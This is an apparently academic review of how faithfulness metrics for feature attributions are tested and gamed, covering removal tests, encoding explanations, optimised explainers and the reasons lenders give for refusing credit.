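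The OpenXAI standard defines the gradient of a linear model as the correct explanation, so the gradient is always perfect by that standard. Under the standards labelled "contribution", the gradient can be perfect only by luck. Close agreement between a metric and one of these standards shows that both measure the same quantity, but it doesn't prove in general that the metric measures faithfulness.

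As with the patterns in time series, a network might rely on only part of the marked region, such as one corner of a square. An answer based on position can therefore be wrong, even though it seems neutral because slopes and contributions can both point to the right place. Nieradzik and colleagues make this objection to all masks drawn around objects.

With this caveat, the shapes give some evidence about the metrics. Domeniconi and colleagues produced heatmaps with ten attribution methods and compared each metric's scores with how closely the heatmaps matched the shapes. Average Drop had the weakest correlation, and their own metric, ARCC, had the strongest. ARCC combines ROAD with two other measures, one of which rewards maps that highlight little of the image. Many of the shapes were deliberately very small, so this reward was bound to raise ARCC's correlation. On FunnyBirds, a separate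 dataset of artificial birds, ARCC and ROAD were about equal. That result is partly circular too, since the FunnyBirds score depends on removing parts of the bird and comparing the change in the model's output with the attribution.

### The data may know something the model doesn't

All the answers computed from a data-generating formula describe the data, but an attribution should describe the model. *XAI-Units* (2025) points out that an imperfectly trained model may not follow the formula, since many different models can fit the same data about equally well. For example, the least-squares model that Hooker and colleagues used to defend ROAR relied on the 12 uninformative features. A benchmark that took the four informative features as the correct answer would therefore have marked an accurate explanation of that model as wrong.

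XAI-Units sets a network's weights by hand, so the correct attributions follow from the network itself. This makes them trustworthy, but developers rarely build models this way. Tomsett and colleagues tried something similar in early experiments, using images generated by simple rules. They could establish the correct attributions only for very simple models, and those findings didn't carry over to their real network.

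*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested four metrics on decision trees, which reach an answer through a visible series of yes-or-no questions. The study relies on the tree's own explanation being exact. But a tree's score stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The exact explanation of a tree therefore isn't an informative slope, and a benchmark built on trees can't show how a metric treats one.

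### Models that depend on one feature

Rawal and colleagues avoided computing a full answer by using models that rely on a single feature to make decisions about real people. One model scored loan applications by gender, and others predicted crime or reoffending from race. All of them came from an earlier attack on LIME and SHAP. The models use only the protected feature on real records, but switch to an irrelevant "foil" feature on the artificial records that LIME or SHAP creates. LIME or SHAP then attributes the predictions to the foil, which hides the discrimination.

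The researchers wrote the explanations themselves. Some correctly named the protected feature as the most important, and others named a foil. A good metric should give the correct explanations a higher average score. They tried this on ten combinations of dataset, attack and number of foils with three metrics:

- PGI adds noise to the features that the explanation calls important and expects a large change in the output. It failed in 3 of the 10 cases.
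- PGU adds noise to the features that the explanation calls unimportant and expects a small change. It failed in 7.
- AXE, their own metric, never runs the model on altered records. It didn't fail.

In one of the loan models, for example, PGI was 0.03 for the correct explanation and 0.15 for the false one. The noise that PGI adds creates artificial records, and the model does respond to the foil on those records. Whether this ranking is wrong therefore depends on whether an explanation should cover behaviour on inputs that never occur, a question that Hooker and colleagues and Hase and colleagues have debated in relation to removal tests. The ranking is wrong for an auditor who wants to know how the model treats real applicants.

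PGI has another problem with models that output only yes or no. Rawal and colleagues consider a model that outputs yes whenever x₁ is positive. At x₁ = 2, small amounts of noise never change the output, so PGI is zero whether the explanation is x₁ or an irrelevant feature. PGI distinguishes the two explanations only when the noise is large enough to push x₁ across the boundary, and much of that noise produces records unlike any in the data.

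AXE uses only predictions the model has already made. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest and finds the records closest to the input on those features alone. If the model's predictions for these neighbours correctly indicate its prediction for the input, the explanation passes. The score is the share of inputs whose explanations pass. For the loan model above, the correct explanations scored 1.00 and the false ones scored 0.68.

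AXE checks whether a feature predicts the model's output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose a loan model depends only on age, and the data also record years of work experience, which closely follow age. An explanation that names experience would be wrong, but AXE would rate it almost as highly as the correct one, because applicants with similar experience are also of similar age. AXE also selects features by the size of their attributions and ignores the sign, so its score stays the same if every sign is reversed and evidence for a class becomes evidence against it. Rawal and colleagues chose cases where a single feature determines the model's output, so neither weakness could show up.

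### Correct explanations need testing too

Nearly all of these studies check that a bad explanation gets a bad score. A metric can pass every such check and still give a bad score to a good explanation, as prediction change does with the correct gradient of a linear model.

Chan and colleagues suggested linear regression as a future test for metrics because its explanation is certain to be faithful. But linear regression has two such explanations, the slopes and the contributions. A benchmark that included both separately would show directly which of them each metric can recognise. Most existing benchmarks include only one or pool the two.

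Authors can currently choose a metric without knowing whether it recognises a wrong explanation. In their reporting checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and accept infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, ROAR, or insertion and deletion. Shanklin and colleagues show that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. These criteria also miss different kinds of error. In the table, a dash means that these studies don't provide a clear result, and "flat or empty" covers maps with the same value almost everywhere.

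| Metric | Random numbers | Edge detector | Flat or empty map | Wrong feature named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, MoRF order | – | Caught | – | – |
| AOPC, LeRF order | Missed: beat two real methods | Missed: among the best | – | – |
| Deletion to black | Mostly missed (2 of 15) | Mostly missed (3 of 15) | – | – |
| Insertion from black | Mostly caught (11 of 15) | Mostly missed (4 of 15) | – | – |
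| Insertion from blur | Mostly caught (12 of 15) | Mostly caught (12 of 15) | – | – |
| One-step pixel changes | Caught (15 of 15) | Caught (15 of 15) | – | – |
| Comprehensiveness | Caught in 76% of pairs | – | – | – |
| Sufficiency | Caught in 74% of pairs | – | – | – |
| Single-feature correlation | Caught | Caught | – | – |
| Monotonicity (XAI-Bench) | Missed | – | – | – |
| ROAR | Mixed: beat a nearly correct answer | – | – | – |
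| ROAD | Caught | – | Caught | – |
| Average Drop | – | – | Missed | – |
| Infidelity, small noise | Mostly caught | – | Can beat correct contributions | – |
| PGI | – | – | – | Missed in 3 of 10 |
| PGU | – | – | – | Missed in 7 of 10 |
| AXE | – | – | – | Caught in 10 of 10 |

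## Can an explanation score well without being faithful?

Nobody designed the wrong explanations in these checks (random numbers, edge detectors and flat maps) to score well, so a metric could reject all of them and still reward an explanation that someone had fitted to it. Several recent attribution methods fit explanations to a removal test by searching for the ranking of features that gets the best score. This search can raise the score a lot on a deep network, where features interact, but not on a linear model, where ranking features by contribution already gives the highest score.

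### Training an explainer on the test

The insertion score is an average over every possible number of kept features:

insertion = (1/d) · Σₖ₌₁ᵈ s(input with only the top k features kept)

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, turn this average into a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network, the explainer, to produce heatmaps for an image classifier whose weights stay fixed. A training step works like this:

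1. The explainer reads the classifier's hidden activations for an image and outputs one number aᵢ per pixel.
2. The program picks a random k, adds random noise to the numbers and keeps the k pixels with the largest results.
3. It replaces all other pixels with black, a blurred copy of the image or random colours.
4. The classifier processes the altered image, and the program records the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the intact image.
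5. The program adjusts the explainer's weights to raise that probability.

Picking k at random gives the right average without running the classifier for all 50,176 values, and Ra-NEM uses only six values per image. The noise makes the explainer try different rankings. Drawing it from a Gumbel distribution makes step 2 equivalent to drawing k pixels one after another with probabilities proportional to exp(aᵢ). Keeping or dropping a pixel is a yes-or-no decision with no useful slope, so when computing the update in step 5, the program treats each pixel as kept to a degree that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the cut-off.

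Training on this objective never removes the top-ranked pixels first. Møller and colleagues present the objective as covering both curves, but their formula for the deletion curve keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the others, which is the LeRF order.

In tests on 1,000 photographs and four classifiers, Ra-NEM averaged 0.494 on the insertion score minus the deletion score, and RISE averaged 0.422. Information Bottleneck Attribution, the closest competitor, averaged 0.455 on the three convolutional networks, where Ra-NEM averaged 0.490. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network, where it scored 0.395 and RISE scored 0.532. After 12 to 16 minutes of training per classifier, Ra-NEM explains an image in 0.004 seconds, while RISE takes about 13 seconds.

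Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train their explainer, AHA, on both insertion and true deletion. They replace sorting with a table that records how strongly each part of the image occupies each rank and changes smoothly with the attributions. During training they rank square regions, using a grid whose size varies at random from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28. They warn that if AHA ranked single pixels, it could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier. They also penalise isolated peaks in the heatmap.

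On 50,000 photographs and a vision transformer, AHA scored 0.473 on the same difference, second to TIS, which removes patches of the image and scored 0.496. AHA reached 0.527 with three extra training steps on each image before the explanation was computed.

### A high score by another route

Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, show what can happen without such precautions. Their Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO) searches for the best pixel ranking on each image separately. It builds five masks that give each pixel a value between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and that keep 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the image. Starting with the smallest mask, EQO takes 100 small steps per mask to raise the logit of the predicted class, with a penalty for keeping too much or too little of the image. Each mask must contain the smaller ones, and the average of the five is the attribution.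 The replacement colour changes at random at every step so that the masks don't depend on one background.

EQO had by far the highest insertion scores in the study, but its heatmaps were scattered fragments. On VGG16, it scored 0.729, while the best existing method scored 0.487.

To find out where the score came from, Zhang and McMillan looked at the channels in a late layer of the network, each of which detects some feature of the image. They ran the network on the intact image and switched off one channel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the predicted class's probability most, until the probability had fallen to half. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels still off and computed

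ρ = insertion score with the channels off / ordinary insertion score

If the kept pixels affect the prediction through the same features as the intact image, ρ should be low. The table shows the results for ResNet50 on 3,000 photographs. The last two rows are versions of EQO with a filter, which I'll discuss after the other columns.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | ρ | Black image turned into requested class |
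|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 | – |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 | – |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.154 | 0.065 | 0.335 | – |
| EQO | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 | 97.1% |
| EQO, strict filter | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 | 0.1% |
| EQO, looser filter | 0.626 | 0.093 | 0.458 | 0.1% |

Existing methods lost more than half of their insertion score when the channels were off, but EQO kept 82%. Its remaining score of roughly 0.70 is still higher than any existing method's score with all channels on. Switching off the same number of random channels in VGG16 changed almost nothing (ρ was about 0.995), so the choice of channels matters. Zhang and McMillan call the effect pathway rerouting, meaning that the network reaches the same class through features that did not support it on the intact image.

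The last column comes from a test in which Zhang and McMillan gave EQO a completely black image and had it aim for each of the 999 classes that the network didn't already predict. EQO could only replace some of the black with another uniform colour, yet on ResNet50 it got the network to predict the target class 97.1% of the time. Since the image was blank, the evidence for the class must have come from the pattern of the mask.

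The third measurement compared the network's hidden activations during the insertion test with those for the intact image. On VGG16, the mean squared difference was 3.62 for EQO and 0.57 for GradCAM++, a variant of GradCAM. The directions of the activations are weaker evidence, because their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.34 for EQO but even lower, 0.26, for Integrated Gradients, which was not fitted to the test.

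A high ρ doesn't prove rerouting by itself, because EQO raises the logit as far as it can, and the same drop in the logit changes the probability less when its lead is large. Suppose that switching off the channels in a two-class network lowers the logit's lead over the other class by 2. If the lead was 2, the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.50, and the ratio is 0.57. If the lead was 6, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.98, and the ratio is 0.98. This effect can't explain the black images, but it could account for part of the gap in ρ.

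ClipGrad, the filter in the last two rows, restricts the search. The strict version blocks any part of an update that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the intact image. The looser version only stops EQO from activating units that were inactive on that image. Both bring ρ back to the range of existing methods and nearly eliminate the black-image effect. They also remove most of EQO's lead over the best existing method, which on ResNet50 falls from 0.283 to 0.024 with the strict version and 0.060 with the looser one. Some of the lost score may have been legitimate, since the filter makes any search harder.

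The measurements don't always agree. Another version of the filter had an ordinary ρ of 0.424 on VGG16 but still turned 95.2% of black images into the requested class. On a vision transformer, where Zhang and McMillan hid image patches instead of switching off channels, EQO's ρ was 0.453, slightly below the values for two existing methods. The problem was clearer from the black images, where the success rate was 99.5%.

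The published tests of Ra-NEM and AHA don't include these measurements, so they don't show whether either method reroutes. Rerouting should be harder for both than for EQO, because each explainer has to work across many images, and AHA also ranks whole regions during training.

### When the selection gives away the answer

On the black images, the mask worked because the network happened to respond to its pattern. A mask can also reveal the class if a second network learns which class each mask stands for. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) found this in methods that train two networks together. A selector picks a few features of the input, and a predictor predicts the class from those features alone.

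One such method, L2X, selected a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. The value of one pixel can't identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the result in the position of the pixel it selected, which the predictor then decoded. Jethani and colleagues prove that one feature is always enough to encode the class this way if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes. These images have 784 pixels and ten classes.

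Jethani and colleagues' remedy, EVAL-X, is a separate predictor trained on inputs with random features hidden. Because the choice of hidden features doesn't depend on the class, EVAL-X can't learn to infer the class from that choice. It was right 11.4% of the time when given the single pixels L2X selected, which is about chance. They also trained a selector, REAL-X, with a predictor trained the same way. REAL-X's selections gave 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with EVAL-X.

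Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give the problem an exact definition. Let v be the set of selected features, a their values and y the class. An explanation is encoding if, for selections that occur with nonzero probability,

P(y | the values of v are a, and the explanation selected v) ≠ P(y | the values of v are a)

In other words, knowing that the explanation chose these features gives information about the class that the features' values don't. One of their examples is an explanation for a diagnosis of pneumonia or a cold that shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour otherwise. Neither feature bears on the diagnosis, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which one is shown.

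Encoding can be much harder to spot when the selected features are relevant. Puli and colleagues consider three coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. The class equals x₁ with probability 0.9 if x₃ is 1, and equals x₂ with probability 0.9 if x₃ is 0. An explanation that selects x₁ in the first case and x₂ in the second seems sensible, but it omits x₃, which determines which of the two is relevant. If x₁ = 1, the class is 1 with probability 0.7. Also knowing that the explanation selected x₁ raises this probability to 0.9, because x₃ must then be 1.

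Jethani and colleagues describe a medical example. In patients with chest pain, the level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray better predicts the risk of death. An explanation that shows only the X-ray omits the troponin level, which is why the X-ray mattered.

ROAR gives the coin-flip explanation a perfect score, because the features that remain after removing the selected one say nothing about the class. EVAL-X does better, but only up to a point. The table gives its score, the average log-probability of the correct class, for four explanations:

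| Selected features | EVAL-X score (higher is better) | Encoding? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.33 | No |
| x₁ if x₃ = 1, otherwise x₂ | −0.44 | Yes |
| Always x₁ | −0.61 | No |
| Always x₃ | −0.69 | No |

The explanation that scores best overall is not an encoding one, and Puli and colleagues prove that this is true for EVAL-X in general. But people usually want short explanations, and the encoding explanation scores best among those with one feature.

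Puli and colleagues therefore measure directly how much information the selection adds to the selected values. They use this to build a score, STRIPE-X, that ranks every explanation that doesn't encode above every one that does. They used it to find encoding in explanations that language models had written for the sentiment of film reviews. Oddly, the ranking also means that an explanation that always shows the patient's hair colour must outrank the coin-flip explanation, because the hair colour explanation doesn't encode, even though the coin-flip explanation at least points to a relevant feature.

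Removal tests that run the original network are less vulnerable to encoding than ROAR, because that network isn't retrained and so can't learn a code. They can still give a good score to an explanation that ranks an important feature too low. Suppose a model outputs x₁ if x₃ = 1 and x₂ otherwise, with input (1, 0, 1) and a baseline of zero. Removing the features in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ gives scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the best possible deletion curve, even though the output depends on x₃ and the explanation ranks it last. An insertion test reveals the problem, because adding the features back in the same order leaves the score at 0 until x₃ is restored.

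### Gaming a text benchmark

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) gave the first large demonstration that removal scores can rise without better explanations, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They kept the explanations the same and changed the model, wrapping a classifier of film reviews in a program that detects whether a text is intact, contains only the highlighted words or lacks them. The program returns the classifier's answer for intact texts, but when the highlighted words are missing, it reports a probability near zero for the class the classifier originally predicted.

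The wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for explanations based on the classifier's attention weights, without changing the classifier's performance on intact reviews. Randomly highlighted words scored 0.65 with the wrapper, well above LIME's 0.38 without it. A developer could use the same trick to make an ordinary classifier look easy to explain, although the metric arguably describes the wrapped model correctly, since the wrapper does change how the model responds to incomplete texts.

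Hsia and colleagues also passed the EVAL-X check by highlighting the words in the review that are most typical, in the training data, of the class the classifier predicted. With ten words, EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time, which was close enough to the classifier's 92.5%. These words do predict the class, so the result doesn't contradict the proof by Puli and colleagues. It shows that words can predict the class well without revealing anything about how the classifier reached its answer.

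### Is the high score earned?

Hsia and colleagues don't object to optimising a metric in itself. They point out that benchmarks are meant to inspire such efforts, and that lowering the error on ImageNet took real advances in computer vision. Someone who defines a faithful attribution as the ranking that best predicts the effects of removal can also argue that searching for that ranking directly is more principled than hoping a gradient or a Shapley value comes close to it. Ra-NEM, AHA and EQO all leave the classifier's weights unchanged, so the pixels they keep do produce the scores on the curve.

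Rerouting doesn't have to count as an error on this view either. If the question is which pixels are enough for the network to predict the class, it doesn't matter which channels carry the signal. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that they use the computation on the intact image as their standard, even though every insertion step changes the hidden activations. They also acknowledge that no value of ρ marks the point where an explanation becomes wrong.

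Møller and colleagues add that the best curve is useful because it shows the highest score that each number of features can achieve. One ranking can do this only if the best set of k features is always part of the best set of k + 1. Interactions between features can break this condition. In the model max(0.4·x₁, x₂·x₃), with every input equal to 1 and a baseline of zero, x₁ is the best single feature, but x₂ and x₃ are the best pair. The order x₂, x₃, x₁ puts the best single feature last, yet its insertion scores of 0, 1 and 1 add up to more than the 0.4, 0.4 and 1 for the order x₁, x₂, x₃. Møller and colleagues reply that any single heatmap assumes such an ordering, and that their method still finds a good compromise when none exists.

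This defence works better for some methods than for others. If a ranking reflects what the network relies on, it should do well on a removal test even though its method never trained on removal. EQO's deletion score on ResNet50 was the worst in the study, so its ranking predicts the effect of restoring pixels but not of removing them. Ra-NEM also trains only on keeping pixels, but it did well on removal. ResNet50's predicted class changed after an average of 17% of the image was removed in Ra-NEM's order, compared with 24% for RISE.

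The new test has to differ in more than its filler colour. EQO was trained with random colours and still had the highest insertion score when the colour was fixed. Schinagl and colleagues made a harder change by testing AHA on ROAD, which fills gaps from neighbouring pixels. AHA scored 0.555 and TIS scored 0.543. Zhang and McMillan haven't tested EQO on ROAD, where a sharp drop would support their interpretation of its insertion score.

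A score may also be only partly specific to the network being explained. When Schinagl and colleagues applied an explainer trained for one vision transformer to another, it still scored 0.650, compared with 0.715 for an explainer trained for the right network. They suggest that accurate networks rely on similar parts of an object. That is plausible, but it also means that an explainer could get most of its score by finding the object, regardless of how the particular network uses it.

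A stronger test would use networks known to rely on different features. Schinagl and colleagues did part of this by adding a small white circle to every training photograph of sunglasses and training a network until it recognised all sunglasses with a circle. AHA, trained on the original network, at first highlighted the usual parts of the image. Over five extra training steps with the altered network, its heatmap moved to the circle, as it should if optimising the score uncovers what a network uses. They did not include a control network trained on photographs where the circle appears equally often in every class. A faithful method would ignore the circle in that network, while one that merely scores well might still highlight it.

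## Can any single number settle whether an explanation is faithful?

Two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders even when nobody has fitted the explanations to either one. Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices behind every metric: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one score.

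### Three choices behind every metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe eight metrics in these terms:

| Metric | Altered inputs | Good response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Change matches the predicted change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Drop grows with the summed attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed | Large drop | One comparison |
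| AOPC | Top 0, 1, 2, … features removed | Large drop | Mean |
| PGI | Noise on the top features | Large change, up or down | Mean |
| Sufficiency | All but the top features removed | Small drop | One comparison |
| Insertion | Top 0, 1, 2, … features restored | High score | Mean |
| PGU | Noise on the other features | Small change | Mean |

AOPC and comprehensiveness differ only in how many features they remove. AOPC differs more from infidelity, which, like faithfulness correlation, uses the attributions to predict how the model will respond. The other six metrics, including AOPC, use the attributions only to choose which features to alter, and they count the same response as good for every explanation.

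Among metrics that use the attributions' numerical values, Subhash and colleagues distinguish those that require larger attributions to go with larger changes in the output from stricter ones that require the two to match exactly.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues' four-feature model shows how much the choices matter. Its score is 20 with all four features, and removing one feature lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 6 for features 3 and 4, 7 for features 2 and 3, and 5 for features 1 and 4. With fewer than two, it is 0.

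Infidelity in this example removes one feature at a time, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the two features with the highest attributions:

| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

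Each attribution does best on one metric. For the last attribution, removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score by 19, to 1, while keeping only those two lowers it by 14, to 6. The table has no sampling error, and the model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Even a single metric can rank the attributions differently depending on how many features it removes. If comprehensiveness removes only the top feature, the three attributions score 12, 3 and 2, so the attribution that came last with two removals now comes first.

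### Is "faithful" an incomplete description?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" is incomplete until someone states what the explanation is supposed to claim. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. The attribution (12, 3, 2, 1) could predict what happens when each feature is removed, rank the features, or pick out the top two. Likewise, highlighted words could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to support it. One of these claims can be true when another is false.

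A rival view is that faithfulness is a single property that the metrics measure imperfectly, so disagreement between them would call for better metrics. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *DeepFaith*. They argue that one explanation can be optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once and could serve as the missing right answer.

Their proof starts by assuming an attribution whose sums correlate as well as possible with the effects of removing features, whichever sets of features are compared. Such an attribution must rank all sets of features correctly, so that a set with a larger sum also has a larger effect when removed. It therefore also gets the best possible deletion, insertion and AOPC scores.

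But the proof doesn't show that such an attribution exists, and for the four-feature model none does. The single removals require a₁ > a₂ > a₃ > a₄, so a₁ + a₂ must be larger than a₃ + a₄. Yet removing features 1 and 2 lowers the score by 14, while removing features 3 and 4 lowers it by 19. Such an attribution does exist if the features don't interact and each one raises the score, as in the linear case that Ancona and colleagues' Proposition 4 covers.

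Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations that approximate this ideal. Over 12 tasks, its explanations had the best overall result on the ten metrics, so a good compromise is possible in practice, at least among metrics of this kind. All ten measure the effects of removing or restoring features. Even their version of infidelity removes random sets of features instead of adding small noise. An explanation could therefore do well on all ten without usefully describing the model's slopes.

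A linear model is a harder case for the view that faithfulness is a single property. In the three-feature example, the slopes score better on small-noise infidelity and the contributions score better on prediction change. The model is fully known and both results are exact, so better measurement can't settle which explanation is more faithful. Someone who holds the single-property view would have to call one of two correct descriptions unfaithful.

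The rival view is still right about some disagreements. Even when the claim is fixed, a metric can measure it badly, for example by using too few perturbations or by feeding the model images it can't process sensibly. Shanklin and colleagues accept this. They think the choice of a filler value can be either part of the claim or a source of measurement error, depending on the setting.

Their argument that the metrics share a standard of accuracy, because they all use the model's scores to evaluate explanations, also has a weak point: their framework includes only metrics that use nothing else about the model. It excludes ROAR, which retrains the network, and would also exclude Zhang and McMillan's test for rerouting, which switches off hidden channels. The dispute over whether rerouting makes an explanation unfaithful is partly about what kind of evidence counts, so stating the claim more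 precisely may not resolve it.

The framework also doesn't rule out bad metrics. A metric could meet all the framework's formal conditions and still reward explanations whose top features can be removed without changing the prediction. Describing a metric's three choices makes them easier to criticise, but the reasons for them have to come from how people want to use the explanation.

### An impossibility result and its limits

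A good score for one claim may be no evidence for another. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a precise version of this for cases where people use contributions to answer questions about a model's behaviour near an input.

It covers methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which are complete (their attributions add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's) and linear (they treat each feature separately when the features don't interact).

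Suppose a user wants to know whether a loan score rises or falls when the applicant's income goes up a little, and has only the attribution to go on. Let p be the user's lowest chance of being right over all the possible models in which the score rises, and q the lowest chance over all those in which it falls. Then

p + q ≤ 1

whatever rule the user follows. A coin flip achieves ½ + ½, and always answering "rises" achieves 1 + 0. No way of reading the attribution guarantees a better result than ignoring it.

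This requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, and some of the baseline must lie outside the range the user is asking about, as a black image or an input of zeros usually does. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks meet this condition.

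The guarantee concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average for a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between ½ and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. Attributions can therefore mislead even when the model isn't contrived.

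People do read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the Shapley values alone.

Running the model can answer such questions directly. Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 ever changes the output by 0.01 or more, and the output can't change faster than the feature does. If it does change by that much, the output must differ from its original value over a stretch of at least 0.01, which is a fifth of the range. A random query then has at least a one in five chance of detecting a difference, and 11 such queries detect it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 91%. If the output is constant over the range, no query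 will falsely detect a difference.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs. That may be acceptable for one important question but not for explaining every prediction.

The theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* is narrower than the title might suggest. It doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions reveal the local behaviour, or to the gradient, which is reliable for small enough changes. It also doesn't show that attributions are wrong as measures of each feature's contribution. Since it is about attribution methods rather than metrics, it doesn't rule out a good test for a well-defined claim.

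Other papers have overstated the theorem. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although the theorem is about methods that have both.

### The reasons for a refused loan

When the law requires an explanation, it may also settle some of the choices behind a metric. Shanklin and colleagues examine the notices that US lenders must send under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act when they refuse credit. These notices must state the principal reasons for the refusal.

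The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau publishes an official interpretation of the regulation that implements the act. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short. The regulation sets no number of reasons, though the interpretation says that more than four are unlikely to help.

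These duties are still in force. A new rule removed Regulation B's "effects test" (disparate impact) in July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), but Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule left the notification requirements in place.

In 2022, researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons given for denying credit. Their procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile. The score is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. The procedure divides the difference in score among the factors and lists those with the largest shares as the reasons.

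Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure amounts to choosing the notice that does best on a version of faithfulness correlation. The metric replaces random groups of factors with the reference profile's values and correlates the drop in score with the share of the named factors in each group. With four factors, it draws groups of one, two and three with probabilities 4/11, 3/11 and 4/11. These probabilities come from the Shapley values, and a lender would need a reason to prefer them to others.

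#### What to compare the applicant with

The lending setting gives more guidance on the choice of reference profile. Applicants want to know why the lender refused them instead of approving them, and a notice should help them see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo researchers allow such a reference, but their example uses a more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

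The regulation itself is less decisive, because the CFPB gives two acceptable methods for credit scores. The first compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and the second uses the average among all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues cite the first to support a reference near the threshold, but the second is equally lawful and can lead to a different answer.

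Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for existing debt. People who only just passed average 30 and 35, and all applicants average 28 and 42. Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant is 10 points short on payment history and 5 on debt, which makes payment history the main reason. Compared with all applicants, the applicant is 8 and 12 points short, which makes debt the main reason.

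#### What to do about interactions

The law leaves even more room for choice when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and utilisation, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries. A notice giving two reasons based on these values would name missed payments and inquiries.

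Yet correcting utilisation alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors would. An applicant 3.5 above the lender's cut-off would get the loan by correcting utilisation but not by correcting the missed payments. And if the utilisation figure were wrong in the applicant's records, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency would choose different notices here. The table compares three possible notices, using the log-odds as the score and the reference profile in place of removed factors:

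| Factors named | Sum of Shapley values | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments, utilisation | 5 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

An applicant looking for the two corrections that would help most should prefer the second notice. The first is better for someone who wants to know which two factors alone would come closest to producing the applicant's score.

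Measuring the effect of changing each factor alone doesn't always work either. If a lender applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the test would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. The law requires accurate reasons but doesn't specify how to divide a joint effect, so a lender has to choose a rule and defend it.

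#### What happens after retraining

Retraining the model can change the reasons as well. Caraker and colleagues proved that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can reflect each model, stay the same after retraining and avoid ties. If two equally good models rely on two features in opposite orders, any ranking that is the same for both and has no ties must be wrong about one of the models. In their example, SHAP can rank income and debt-to-income ratio first about half the time each over 20 retrainings on the same data.

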